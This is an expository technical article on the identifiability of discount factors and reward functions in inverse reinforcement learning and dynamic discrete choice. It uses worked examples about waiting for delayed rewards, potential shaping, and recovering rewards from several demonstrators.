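# Identifiability of a principal's discount factor in inverse reinforcement learning

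## Rewards, discount factors and what choices can show

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores each outcome. The inverse methods infer the reward from the behaviour. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, reports that the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

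Delay makes it harder to infer what a person values from their choices. Suppose that each month a person can book a restaurant meal for tonight or, for the same money, a ticket to a concert five months away. Most people would call the concert the bigger treat, but this person books the meal every month. They may care little about concerts, or they may love them but give little weight to anything five months away. The bookings would be the same in either case. An assistant acting for this person would want to treat the two cases differently, and one that serves several people at once would need to know which case it faced before weighing one person's later benefit against another's sooner one.

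### The decision model

The *demonstrator*, whom papers often call the "expert", is the person whose choices are recorded. The *principal* is the person an assistant acts for. In the concert case, they are the same person.

Both fields model the demonstrator with a Markov decision process. In each period, here a month, the demonstrator is in a *state* s, which includes all present circumstances that affect the choice and what can follow, such as this month's offers and any tickets already in the drawer. The demonstrator takes an *action* a. The *environment* T gives the probability T(s′|s,a) that the next state is s′, so it includes the risk that the band cancels. The *reward function* r(s,a), which economists call flow utility, is the immediate worth to the demonstrator of taking action a in state s. A *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.

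The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies a reward's weight for each period of delay. Consider a person choosing between dinner tonight, which they value at 4, and a ticket to a concert five periods away, which they value at 10. If γ = 0.9, the concert is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 today, so they buy the ticket. If γ = 0.5, it is worth 10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31, so they go to dinner. But a person with γ = 0.9 who values the concert at only 5 also goes to dinner, since 5 × 0.9⁵ is just under 3.

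The demonstrator's aim is to make the expected value of the sum of γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ), over all periods t from now on, as large as possible. The *value function* V(s) is the largest such total that the demonstrator can expect from state s, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a] }

where E averages over next states with the probabilities in T. Since V stands on both sides, the equation is a condition to solve. It has exactly one solution, because γ is below 1: put any guess for V into the right-hand side, feed the result back in, and each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

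The expression in braces is the action's long-run value, Q(s,a). It adds the immediate reward to the discounted future value, and only the sum affects what the demonstrator does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, attribute the whole difficulty of the inverse problem to this fact. Without some restriction on the reward function, a record of choices in one environment is consistent with every discount factor.

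### Why noisy choices say more than consistent ones

A demonstrator who follows the Bellman equation to the letter takes the same action every time the same state comes round, ties aside. Real people do not, and a model that gives the meal probability one cannot account for a single concert ticket. So both fields work with *soft-optimal choice*, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

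π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ)

Machine-learning papers call this formula softmax and economists call it multinomial logit. The *noise scale* λ sets how random the choices are. As λ falls towards zero, the probability of the best action approaches one, and as λ grows, the actions become equally likely. In the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) is still r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a], but V(s) is now λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), a smoothed version of the maximum.

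Taking logarithms of the choice rule shows what the noise is good for:

λ log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

The frequency of each choice measures the gap in long-run value between the options. A person who books the meal in 73 per cent of months values it above the ticket by one unit of λ, and one who books it in 88 per cent values it above the ticket by two. A perfectly consistent person who prefers the meal books it every month, however small or large the gap. Cao and colleagues point out that one could fit such a record by giving the chosen action any positive reward and every other action zero.

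*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this formally. Given γ and T, an optimal policy is consistent with every reward function that makes the same actions optimal. A soft-optimal policy is consistent with a much narrower set of reward functions. The same holds for a common variant called Boltzmann rationality, in which the demonstrator chooses noisily but plans as if all its later choices will be optimal.

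In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) constructed decision problems with one state and two actions in which Boltzmann-rational choices reveal the reward completely, while perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about it. They also simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including noise, over-optimism and short-sightedness, on 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and 64 candidate reward functions. Seven of the eight had at least one setting at which the choices carried more information about the reward than rational choices did.

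However, the observer in those runs knew exactly how the simulated person made decisions, including how they discounted, which is what is in doubt in the concert case. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a systematically biased person as merely noisy, the inference could be worse than if the observer had ignored the choices altogether. The extra information also depends on the form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. In the soft-optimal model, people make more mistakes when little is at stake. If someone instead made a mistake on one choice in ten whatever the stakes, they would pick the option they preferred 90 per cent of the time whether the preference was faint or strong, and the observer could not tell which it was.

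Even in the soft-optimal model the gap comes out only in units of λ. Double every reward and double λ, and no choice probability moves, an equivalence that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes and activities, lists among the basic limits on what behaviour can show. Inferred rewards therefore have no absolute size. (Anyone who goes to the sources should watch the letter β. Economists write it for the discount factor, while Skalse and Chan and their colleagues use it for 1/λ.)

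### One model under two names

The two fields arrived at the soft-optimal rule by different routes and tell different stories about where the randomness comes from.

In dynamic discrete choice models, the demonstrator always picks the best action, but an observer sees only some of the reasons for the choice. Each action has a taste shock ε(a), which might reflect that the person is hungry, or tired, or has a friend in town. The demonstrator knows these shocks and chooses the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, with mean zero and scale λ, then the soft-optimal formula gives the exact probability that action a is best. The expected value of the best action is λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), the smoothed maximum from before.

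Inverse reinforcement learning uses a bonus for spreading probability across actions instead of hidden tastes. In each period, the demonstrator receives λ times the entropy of the policy, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is greatest when all actions are equally likely. Maximising reward plus bonus gives the same formula for the choice probabilities.

Rawat and Rust explain why the two routes give the same policy. A person takes a rarely chosen action only when it receives a large shock in its favour, and the expected shock of a chosen action is −λ log π(a|s). The average of this quantity over the actions is the entropy bonus, so the bonus in one field equals the expected value of the unobserved taste shocks in the other. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence in full for λ = 1. Under both accounts, a given reward function and discount factor produce the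 same long-run values, policy and probabilities for every sequence of states and actions, so no record of states and actions, however long, can distinguish them.

This means that a result about discount factors in either field carries over to the other. It does not settle what the noise in people's choices means. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and prefer to explain the noise by hidden tastes. The answer matters for an assistant, because the occasional concert ticket is what the person wanted that month if it reflects a passing mood, but not if it was a slip. Both accounts also assume that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time. Rawat and Rust call these assumptions restrictive, and say that independence is assumed for computational convenience. A craving for restaurant food that lasts all winter would violate it.

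### Identification and estimation

An observer may be unable to determine someone's discount factor because there is too little data, which is a problem of *estimation*, or because no amount of that kind of data could determine it, which is a problem of *identification*. To study identification, researchers assume perfect, unlimited data and ask what could be learned from them. Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the classic reason for this assumption. No finite number of observations provides exact knowledge of a probability distribution, but supposing that we have such knowledge cleanly separates identification from estimation.

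Estimation is easy to separate from identification in the decision model. Estimation means recovering the policy and T from the record. Cao and colleagues note that counting recovers the policy, because the share of visits to state s on which the demonstrator took action a converges to π(a|s) as the record grows. Similar counts recover T. The identification problem is to recover the reward from π and T, along with γ if it is unknown, and more counting does not help with that.

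Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics. Discussing discount factors mainly requires two, and Kline and Tamer (2022) define both in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*. An unknown is *point identified* if the assumptions and perfect data together allow only one value. Otherwise, the values that remain possible form an *identified set*. Strictly, an identified set may include values that a better argument would rule out, and it is "sharp" if it includes none, but "the identified set" usually means the sharp one. In machine learning, the corresponding set for rewards is called the "feasible reward set", as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

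In the concert case, let λ be 1 and the meal be worth 4, and suppose that neither booking affects later offers. A person with γ = 0.5 who values the concert at 10 books the meal in 98 per cent of months. An observer with unlimited data can infer from that percentage that the concert is worth 0.31 to the person five months ahead. If the observer also knows that the concert is worth 10 on the night, γ must be 0.5, so it is point identified. If the observer knows only that the concert is worth no more than 10, the identified set for γ runs from 0.5 up to 1. With no information about the concert's worth, every γ above zero is possible. For example, a person with γ = 0.9 who values the concert at 0.53 would book the meal just as often.

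Estimation error adds further uncertainty. In the favourable case, where the observer knows the concert is worth 10, a 50-month record gives an estimate of γ of 0.40 if the person bought one ticket and 0.61 if they bought two. A longer record would narrow that gap, but no record, however long, would shrink the identified set in the other cases.

Researchers usually reach a single answer by making assumptions about the rewards and the discount factor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the standard assumption for rewards, which fixes the reward of one reference action in every state. Rawat and Rust report that economists often treat the discount factor as known in advance.

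### Why the reward itself matters

An assistant that only had to carry on as before could copy the policy, booking the meal in 98 months out of a hundred, without working out why the principal makes those choices. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning, and it works while circumstances stay the same.

If the concert is one month away instead of five, the person with γ = 0.5, who values the concert at 10, discounts it to 5. That is more than the meal is worth, so this person books the meal in only 27 per cent of months. The shorter wait makes little difference to the person with γ = 0.9, who values the concert at 0.53 and still books the meal in 97 per cent of months. Their earlier records were identical, so a copy of the old policy would still predict that both book the meal in 98 per cent of months.

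Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour can fail under a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so past data held almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Such forecasts depend on the inferred reward being right, and Rawat and Rust warn that reward functions that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

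An observer can make some predictions without resolving the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues argue that the ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* makes the same point about estimating such answers. Suppose the restaurant gets worse and the meal's reward drops from 4 to 3, with the concert still five months off. Both people now book the meal in 94 per cent of months, so an observer can predict the change without knowing which of the two is choosing. The observer still cannot tell from the bookings how much the concert would mean to this person on the night.

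## Why one record of choices fits every discount factor

The concert case involved one repeated choice, but a richer record, with many states and many kinds of choice, does not reveal the discount factor either. If the record comes from one person in one environment, and the observer knows nothing in advance about the rewards, then every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits the record perfectly. Economists and machine-learning researchers have both arrived at this result. The proof is short and follows in full after a small example.

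### A small reward now or a larger one later

Suppose that a person can take a reward of 1 now or wait two periods for a reward of x. Nothing else follows from the choice, waiting is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, and λ is 1. Taking the early reward has a long-run value of 1 and waiting has a long-run value of γ²x, so the log odds of waiting are

log [π(wait) / π(take)] = γ²x − 1

The person faces this choice many times and waits on 65 per cent of occasions. The log odds of waiting are then 0.62, so γ²x must be 1.62. A person with γ = 0.9 who values the later reward twice as much as the early one fits the record, because 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. Someone with γ = 0.5 would behave identically if they valued the later reward 6.48 times as much as the early one, because 0.25 × 6.48 is also 1.62.

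More repetitions would not show how much of the 1.62 comes from γ and how much from x. Offers of the same reward at other delays could let the observer distinguish the two people, but only if the observer assumes that x stays the same across offers.

As γ falls, x has to grow quickly to compensate, reaching 162 at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0 no value of x works, since a person who ignores the future gets nothing from a reward two periods away. This exception assumes that choosing to wait brings no immediate reward. If it brought an immediate reward of 1.62, perhaps because the person enjoys having something to look forward to, then someone with γ = 0 would also wait 65 per cent of the time.

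### A reward function for every discount factor

Cao and colleagues proved the general version. Take any environment T, noise scale λ and discount factor γ, and any policy π that gives every action a probability above zero. Now choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

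The formula comes from rearranging the soft-optimal choice rule. Since V(s) is λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), the rule is the same as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

and solving for r gives the formula, with the person's actual value function V in place of v. Every reward function that fits the policy therefore has this form.

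It remains to show that any v will do, including one picked at random. Define r by the formula and try v as a guess for the value function. The long-run value of action a is then r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), which simplifies to λ log π(a|s) + v(s), because the terms in T cancel. The smoothed maximum of these values over actions is

λ log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

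since the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the smoothed Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function. The gap between each action's long-run value and v(s) is λ log π(a|s), and the choice rule turns that gap back into π(a|s).

Cao and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as known and try to identify only the reward. But their argument requires only that γ be below 1, so it works equally well with 0.2, 0.5 or 0.99. For each value, it gives reward functions that produce exactly the observed policy, so the policy can't rule out any discount factor below 1.

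The formula also shows how to move from one explanation to another. If we change the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂ and add (γ₁ − γ₂) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) to the reward for each action, v stays the same, because the change in immediate reward exactly offsets the change in discounted future value. In the waiting example, the patient person has γ = 0.9 and x = 2, so the later reward is worth 1.8 to them one period before it arrives. Lowering γ to 0.5 means adding 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 to the reward for choosing to wait and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the reward in the period in between. Someone with γ = 0.5 who values the later reward at only 2, but gets this much pleasure from anticipating it, also has a total of 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.62 in favour of waiting. Without that pleasure, they would have to value the later reward at 6.48 to reach the same total.

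The simplest explanation sets v to zero in every state, which leaves r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this reward as a starting point for recovering others. In the waiting example, the reward is −0.43 for waiting and −1.05 for taking. The average reward is about −0.65 and the entropy bonus is about 0.65, so they cancel and the state has zero value. When every state has zero value, there is no future value to discount, and γ drops out. The same behaviour therefore fits a person who ignores the future, just as saving for retirement could be explained by a liking for making deposits.

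Some inverse reinforcement learning methods build in that reading. An early family, based on maximum entropy, assumes that a whole sequence of states and actions becomes more likely as its total reward rises. Cao and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming a constant value function, so many of these methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. They can still reproduce the behaviour, since a constant value function fits it as well as any other. But the numbers they return as rewards may include much of what the person expected to gain later.

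### Counting the unknowns

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function consists of |S||A| numbers. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) free choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, the values v(s), and an unknown γ adds one more. With ten states and four actions, for example, there are 40 rewards and γ to recover from 30 free probabilities, which leaves 11 numbers undetermined. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, also count |S| + 1 more unknowns than equations in the model.

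The standard assumption about rewards fixes the reward of one reference action in every state. This determines |S| of the unknowns but not the discount factor γ. For each value of γ, exactly one reward function then fits the record of choices, instead of a whole family.

In the waiting example, suppose the observer knows that the early reward is worth 1 and the later one 2, but doesn't know w, the immediate reward of choosing to wait. The record requires w + 2γ² − 1 = 0.62, so w = 1.62 − 2γ². It therefore fits a person with γ = 0.9 who is indifferent to waiting itself (w = 0), one with γ = 0.5 who enjoys it (w = 1.12), and one with γ = 0.95 who mildly dislikes it (w ≈ −0.19). To determine γ, the observer must also know w.

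Researchers commonly set the reference rewards to zero. In the example, this would make both the early and the later reward zero, so w would be 0.62 at every γ and a liking for waiting would explain all the waiting. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that this normalisation can change a model's predictions about new circumstances, even though choice data alone can never refute it.

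### What economists had already shown

Abbring and Daljord trace the result that the discount factor is not identified to Lemma 3.3 of Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, and to Proposition 2 of Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. Magnac and Thesmar use a two-period model to measure how much the data leave undetermined. An observer sees the state and choice in each period, and knows how the first choice affects the second period's state.

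Magnac and Thesmar begin their proof with a 1993 result from Hotz and Miller. If the distribution of the taste shocks is known, the differences in long-run value between actions can be computed from the choice probabilities. For Gumbel shocks, these differences are the log odds. Magnac and Thesmar then use the Bellman equations to turn long-run values into immediate rewards, which requires them to specify the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the worth of the reference action in both periods. Each specification gives exactly one set of rewards for the remaining actions, and different specifications give different sets that all fit the data equally well.

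Choices also cannot reveal the shape of the noise, which Cao and colleagues take as given. If the noise followed a distribution other than the Gumbel, waiting 65 per cent of the time would imply a gap other than 0.62.

Magnac and Thesmar also note that in a one-off choice, the log odds measure the difference in immediate reward between the options. This no longer holds once the future matters. In the waiting example, the early option is better by 1 in immediate reward, yet the log odds of waiting are 0.62. A researcher who read them as a difference in immediate reward would get the sign wrong. Magnac and Thesmar credit the general point to Charles Manski, who showed in 1993 that any model of a forward-looking person predicts the same choices as a model of someone with a discount factor of zero. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) cite the same work for the conclusion that choices cannot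 identify the discount factor and an unrestricted reward function together.

With unrestricted rewards, the model fits the data perfectly at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, so comparing the fits cannot show which value is right. Abbring and Daljord observe that no data on choices and states could falsify such a model, so a good fit is not even evidence that the person plans ahead. If one discount factor does fit better, the difference must come from some restriction on the rewards, such as the assumption that reward is a linear function of price and income. Such restrictions can be reasonable, and Komarova and colleagues proved that parametric ones can identify γ. But the resulting estimate is only as reliable as the restriction, and Abbring and Daljord complain that many such restrictions lack an economic justification.

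### Potential shaping

Machine-learning researchers know the ambiguity at a single discount factor as *potential shaping*. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 as a way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Choose a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that an action leads for certain to a state with potential 10. Shaping takes 9 from the reward for the action and adds 10 to the reward in the next period. Since 10 next period is worth 9 now, the person neither gains nor loses by choosing the action. The same cancellation happens at every step. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

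(Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)) + γ(Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)) + γ²(Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)) + … = Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains in the total. The person is already in that state, so no action can change the total, and every choice probability stays the same.

In the theorem of Cao and colleagues, v is the potential, and shaping the reward λ log π(a|s) with v gives their formula. Kang's matching result is that, with γ and T fixed, two reward functions have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity in the reward for an observer who knows γ.

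An observer who does not know γ faces a further ambiguity, because the cancellation works at only one discount factor. For a person with γ = 0.5, a gain of 10 next period is worth 5 now. A loss of 9 today followed by that gain leaves them 4 worse off, and they will start to avoid the action. In general, if the shaping uses γ but the person discounts by γ′, the additions sum to

Φ(s₀) + (γ′ − γ) (Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …)

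which depends on the states the person goes on to visit, and so on what they do. A change to the reward that is harmless at one discount factor alters behaviour at another. This is also why one cannot take a reward function fitted at γ = 0.9, swap in γ = 0.5 and expect the same choices. The record fits every discount factor, but each one needs its own rewards.

### Choices without noise

All of this assumes soft-optimal choice. A perfectly consistent person reveals less, as the meal bookings showed. If the later reward x is worth 2 and waiting is neutral, a consistent person waits whenever 2γ² is greater than 1, that is, when γ is above 0.707. People with γ = 0.75 and γ = 0.99 would therefore both wait every time. Under soft-optimal choice they would wait 53 and 72 per cent of the time, and an observer who knew that x was 2 could calculate each person's discount factor from those rates.

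If x is unknown, consistent choices reveal nothing about γ. A person who always waits could have any discount factor above zero, provided x is greater than 1/γ², and one who always takes the early reward could have any discount factor, including zero, provided x is small enough.

The problem is worse with more states and actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes every constant reward, because if every action in every state gives the same reward, all plans have the same total and every policy is optimal at every discount factor. Ruling out constant rewards does not solve this, because a reward of 1 for each recorded action and 0 for every other, as described earlier for the meal bookings, also works at every discount factor.

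### Fixing the discount factor by convention

A researcher can deal with this by assuming a discount factor. Hao and colleagues report that most empirical studies fix its annual value somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99, and Abbring and Daljord give 0.95 as a typical choice. This is harmless if the goal is to reproduce behaviour in the same environment. In the waiting example, a researcher who assumes γ = 0.95 will infer that the later reward is worth 1.80 and correctly predict 65 per cent waiting, even if the person's real discount factor is 0.5.

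An assistant may need more than that even in the same environment. Suppose a person faces two unrelated choices, one today and one in two periods, and the assistant can secure the person's favoured option in only one of them. In the record, the log odds for the favoured option are 0.62 today and 1 later. Giving up today's option loses 0.62. Giving up the later one loses γ² as seen from today, which is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 0.5. The assistant should therefore protect the later choice for a patient person and today's choice for an impatient one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, once γ and T are fixed, all the rewards that fit a policy agree on how much better one plan is than another, so the only remaining uncertainty in this case is about γ.

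Predictions about a changed environment are more exposed. Suppose that a bonus worth 1 is added to the later reward. The log odds of waiting rise by γ², so people who behaved identically before the bonus now behave differently:

| Discount factor | Later reward that fits the record | Waits before the bonus | Waits after the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18.00 | 65% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6.48 | 65% | 70% |
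| 0.7 | 3.31 | 65% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 65% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 1.80 | 65% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 1.65 | 65% | 83% |

A researcher who had fixed γ at 0.95 would predict 82 per cent, but if the person's discount factor were 0.5, the true figure would be 70 per cent. Other changes, like the restaurant's decline in the concert case, do not expose the mistake. If the later reward doubles, every row of the table gives 90 per cent, because the prediction depends on γ and x only through the product γ²x, which can be inferred from the record. The bonus exposes the mistake because the prediction then also depends on γ² separately from x.

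The formula of Cao and colleagues shows why changing T is risky in general. A fitted reward contains a term in γ, v and the old T that cancels against the future value the model assigns to each action. When T changes, the future values change but this term stays the same, so the two no longer cancel. The predictions then depend on guesses about γ and v that made no difference before.

How much this matters depends on how far people's discount factors lie from the values researchers usually assume. Hao and colleagues list five recent studies that estimated the discount factor instead of assuming it and found values below 0.9. In one of them, *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies* (2012), Yao and colleagues followed mobile-phone users who moved from a simple tariff to a more complicated one. They inferred how much users valued calls from choices in which the future did not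 matter, then used those values to estimate a weekly discount factor of 0.90. Researchers typically assume 0.995. Over 52 weeks, a reward keeps 77 per cent of its weight at a discount factor of 0.995, but less than half of one per cent at 0.90. Yao and colleagues found that assuming 0.995 would have understated the price coefficient, which measures how strongly users respond to price, by 16 per cent.

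A more careful researcher can repeat the analysis with several discount factors and see whether the conclusions change. Hao and colleagues cite two studies that did this with values around the one in their main analysis. The check is worth making, but a narrow range can make a wrong prediction look reliable. In the waiting example, the prediction after the bonus varies only between 81 and 83 per cent for discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99. If the person's discount factor is 0.5, all of these predictions are more than ten percentage points too high.

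## Recovering rewards when discount factors are known

A second record of choices can supply what one record lacks. Take the person who waits for the later reward on 65 per cent of occasions, and suppose the observer knows that this person has γ = 0.9. A friend with exactly the same rewards but γ = 0.5 gets the same offer and waits on 38 per cent of occasions. Write x for the later reward, and c for the immediate reward of waiting minus that of taking the early reward. The log odds of waiting give one equation for each of them:

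c + 0.81x = 0.62

c + 0.25x = −0.50

Subtracting removes c and leaves 0.56x = 1.12, so the later reward is worth 2 and c is −1. The two friends' shared feeling about waiting itself cancels, leaving the effect of their different discount factors on the later reward.

### Subtracting one record from another

Cao and colleagues proved that this works far beyond the waiting example. Let two demonstrators share the reward function r and the noise scale λ, but differ in discount factor, in environment, or in both. Number their policies, discount factors, environments and value functions 1 and 2. Each policy, combined with its value function, determines the reward, so there are two expressions for the same r(s,a). Setting them equal makes the reward drop out:

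λ log [π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)] = γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − v₁(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

The observer knows the left-hand side from the two records, and knows both discount factors and both environments. Only the value functions v₁ and v₂ are unknown, and they enter linearly, so there are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns.

Having plenty of equations is not enough, since some may repeat others. Cao and colleagues therefore define a condition on the two decision problems. They are *value-distinguishing* if, whenever two functions u₁ and u₂ on the states satisfy

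u₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) u₁(s′) = u₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) u₂(s′) for every s and a,

at least one of the two functions is constant.

The left-hand side is a potential-shaping change to the reward that leaves demonstrator 1's policy unchanged, and the right-hand side is one that leaves demonstrator 2's policy unchanged. If the two sides are equal, the same change affects neither policy, so it can't be detected from either demonstrator's behavior. Constant functions always produce such a change, because they add the same amount to every reward. In a value-distinguishing pair, only constant functions produce one.

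The theorem is that, for a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward function fits both records or exactly one does, up to an added constant. Any two solutions of a set of linear equations differ by a solution of the same equations with the left-hand side set to zero. Those zeroed equations are the ones in the definition of a value-distinguishing pair, so the difference must be constant. The observer therefore knows v₁ up to an added constant k. Adding k to v₁ adds (1 − γ₁)k to every reward, which changes no choices, so choices alone cannot determine k.

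A small example shows the method at work. Each year a person lives in a village or a city and decides whether to stay or move. A year in the village is worth 1 more than a year in the city, moving costs 1, and λ is 1. Two people with these rewards behave as follows:

| Discount factor | Stays when in the village | Stays when in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 59% |

Let d₁ be how much higher the patient person's long-run value is in the village than in the city, and d₂ the same for the impatient person. The gap between their log odds of staying in the village gives one equation. Comparing the equation for staying in the village with the equation for staying in the city gives another:

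0.9d₁ − 0.5d₂ = 0.778

−0.1d₁ + 0.5d₂ = 0.487

Adding them gives 0.8d₁ = 1.265, so d₁ is 1.58. The reward formula then gives all four rewards. If staying in the city counts as 0, then staying in the village is worth 1, leaving the village 0 and leaving the city −1.

One equation is also redundant. The log odds in the city give 0.778 again with the sign reversed, and if they did not, no common reward could exist. The observer can therefore use two records to test the assumption of a shared reward, though the test is weak here. It would detect a difference in the two people's moving costs, but not a disagreement about how pleasant the village is. In that second case, the observer would get a perfect fit from a reward function that may belong to neither person. More actions provide more checks. With ten states and five actions there are 50 equations, of which at most 19 are independent, so at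 least 31 serve as checks.

### When two discount factors are enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this definition, which is awkward to verify by hand, into a test that a computer can run. For demonstrator i, γᵢ is the discount factor and Tᵢₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. The test places I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action, where I is the identity matrix, and stacks the results for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows. With three demonstrators, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3|S|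 − 1.

The test becomes simpler when both demonstrators act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors. Pick one action, subtract each other action's transition table from its table, and stack the differences. The reward is recoverable if and only if the stack has rank |S| − 1. To see why this is enough, suppose that some change to the reward is invisible in both records. Then

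u₁ − u₂ = Tₐ(γ₁u₁ − γ₂u₂) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so every difference between transition tables must map γ₁u₁ − γ₂u₂ to zero. If the rank is |S| − 1, only constant functions have that property, so γ₁u₁ − γ₂u₂ is constant, and therefore u₁ − u₂ is constant. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, u₁ and u₂ must each be constant.

The discount factors do not appear in this version of the test, so with perfect data, an environment that suffices for 0.9 and 0.5 also suffices for 0.9 and 0.89. The test depends on whether the demonstrator's actions lead to sufficiently varied places. The village example passes, but the waiting example fails because the person has a choice in only one state. The calculation there worked only because the period between the choice and the later reward was known to bring nothing. If that period might bring a reward m, perhaps the pleasure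 of anticipation, we can infer from the two records only that 0.4m + 0.56x = 1.12. A later reward of 2 with no anticipation fits, and so does a later reward of 1 with anticipation worth 1.4. A record from a third friend with another known discount factor would determine both rewards.

Cao and colleagues found one class of problems in which two different discount factors always suffice. The state and action are real numbers, such as the temperature of a room and the setting of its heater. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of the state and action. In this *linear-quadratic* case, the soft-optimal policy is a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state, and the value function has the form β₂s² + β₁s + β₀. A single record therefore leaves only β₂ and β₁ undetermined, apart from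 the usual constant, whereas in the general problem it leaves one number undetermined for every state.

For one record, the possible coefficients on s², sa and a² form a line in three-dimensional space, and β₂ determines the point on that line. Once β₂ is known, the possible coefficients on s and a form a line in a plane, and β₁ determines the point on that line. Another demonstrator gives another pair of lines. Lines that are not parallel intersect in at most one point, and the intersections give the reward. If the lines in three-dimensional space do not intersect, the demonstrators have no common reward.

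The direction of each line in the plane, (γμₛ − 1, γμₐ), depends on the discount factor γ, where μₛ and μₐ are the effects of the present state and action on the average next state. Two such lines are parallel only if μₐ(γ₁ − γ₂) is zero, so any two different discount factors are enough, provided that the action changes the average next state. We can't learn which temperatures someone likes by watching them turn the dial of a disconnected heater. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the reward is quadratic, which rules out most of the reward functions that would otherwise fit.

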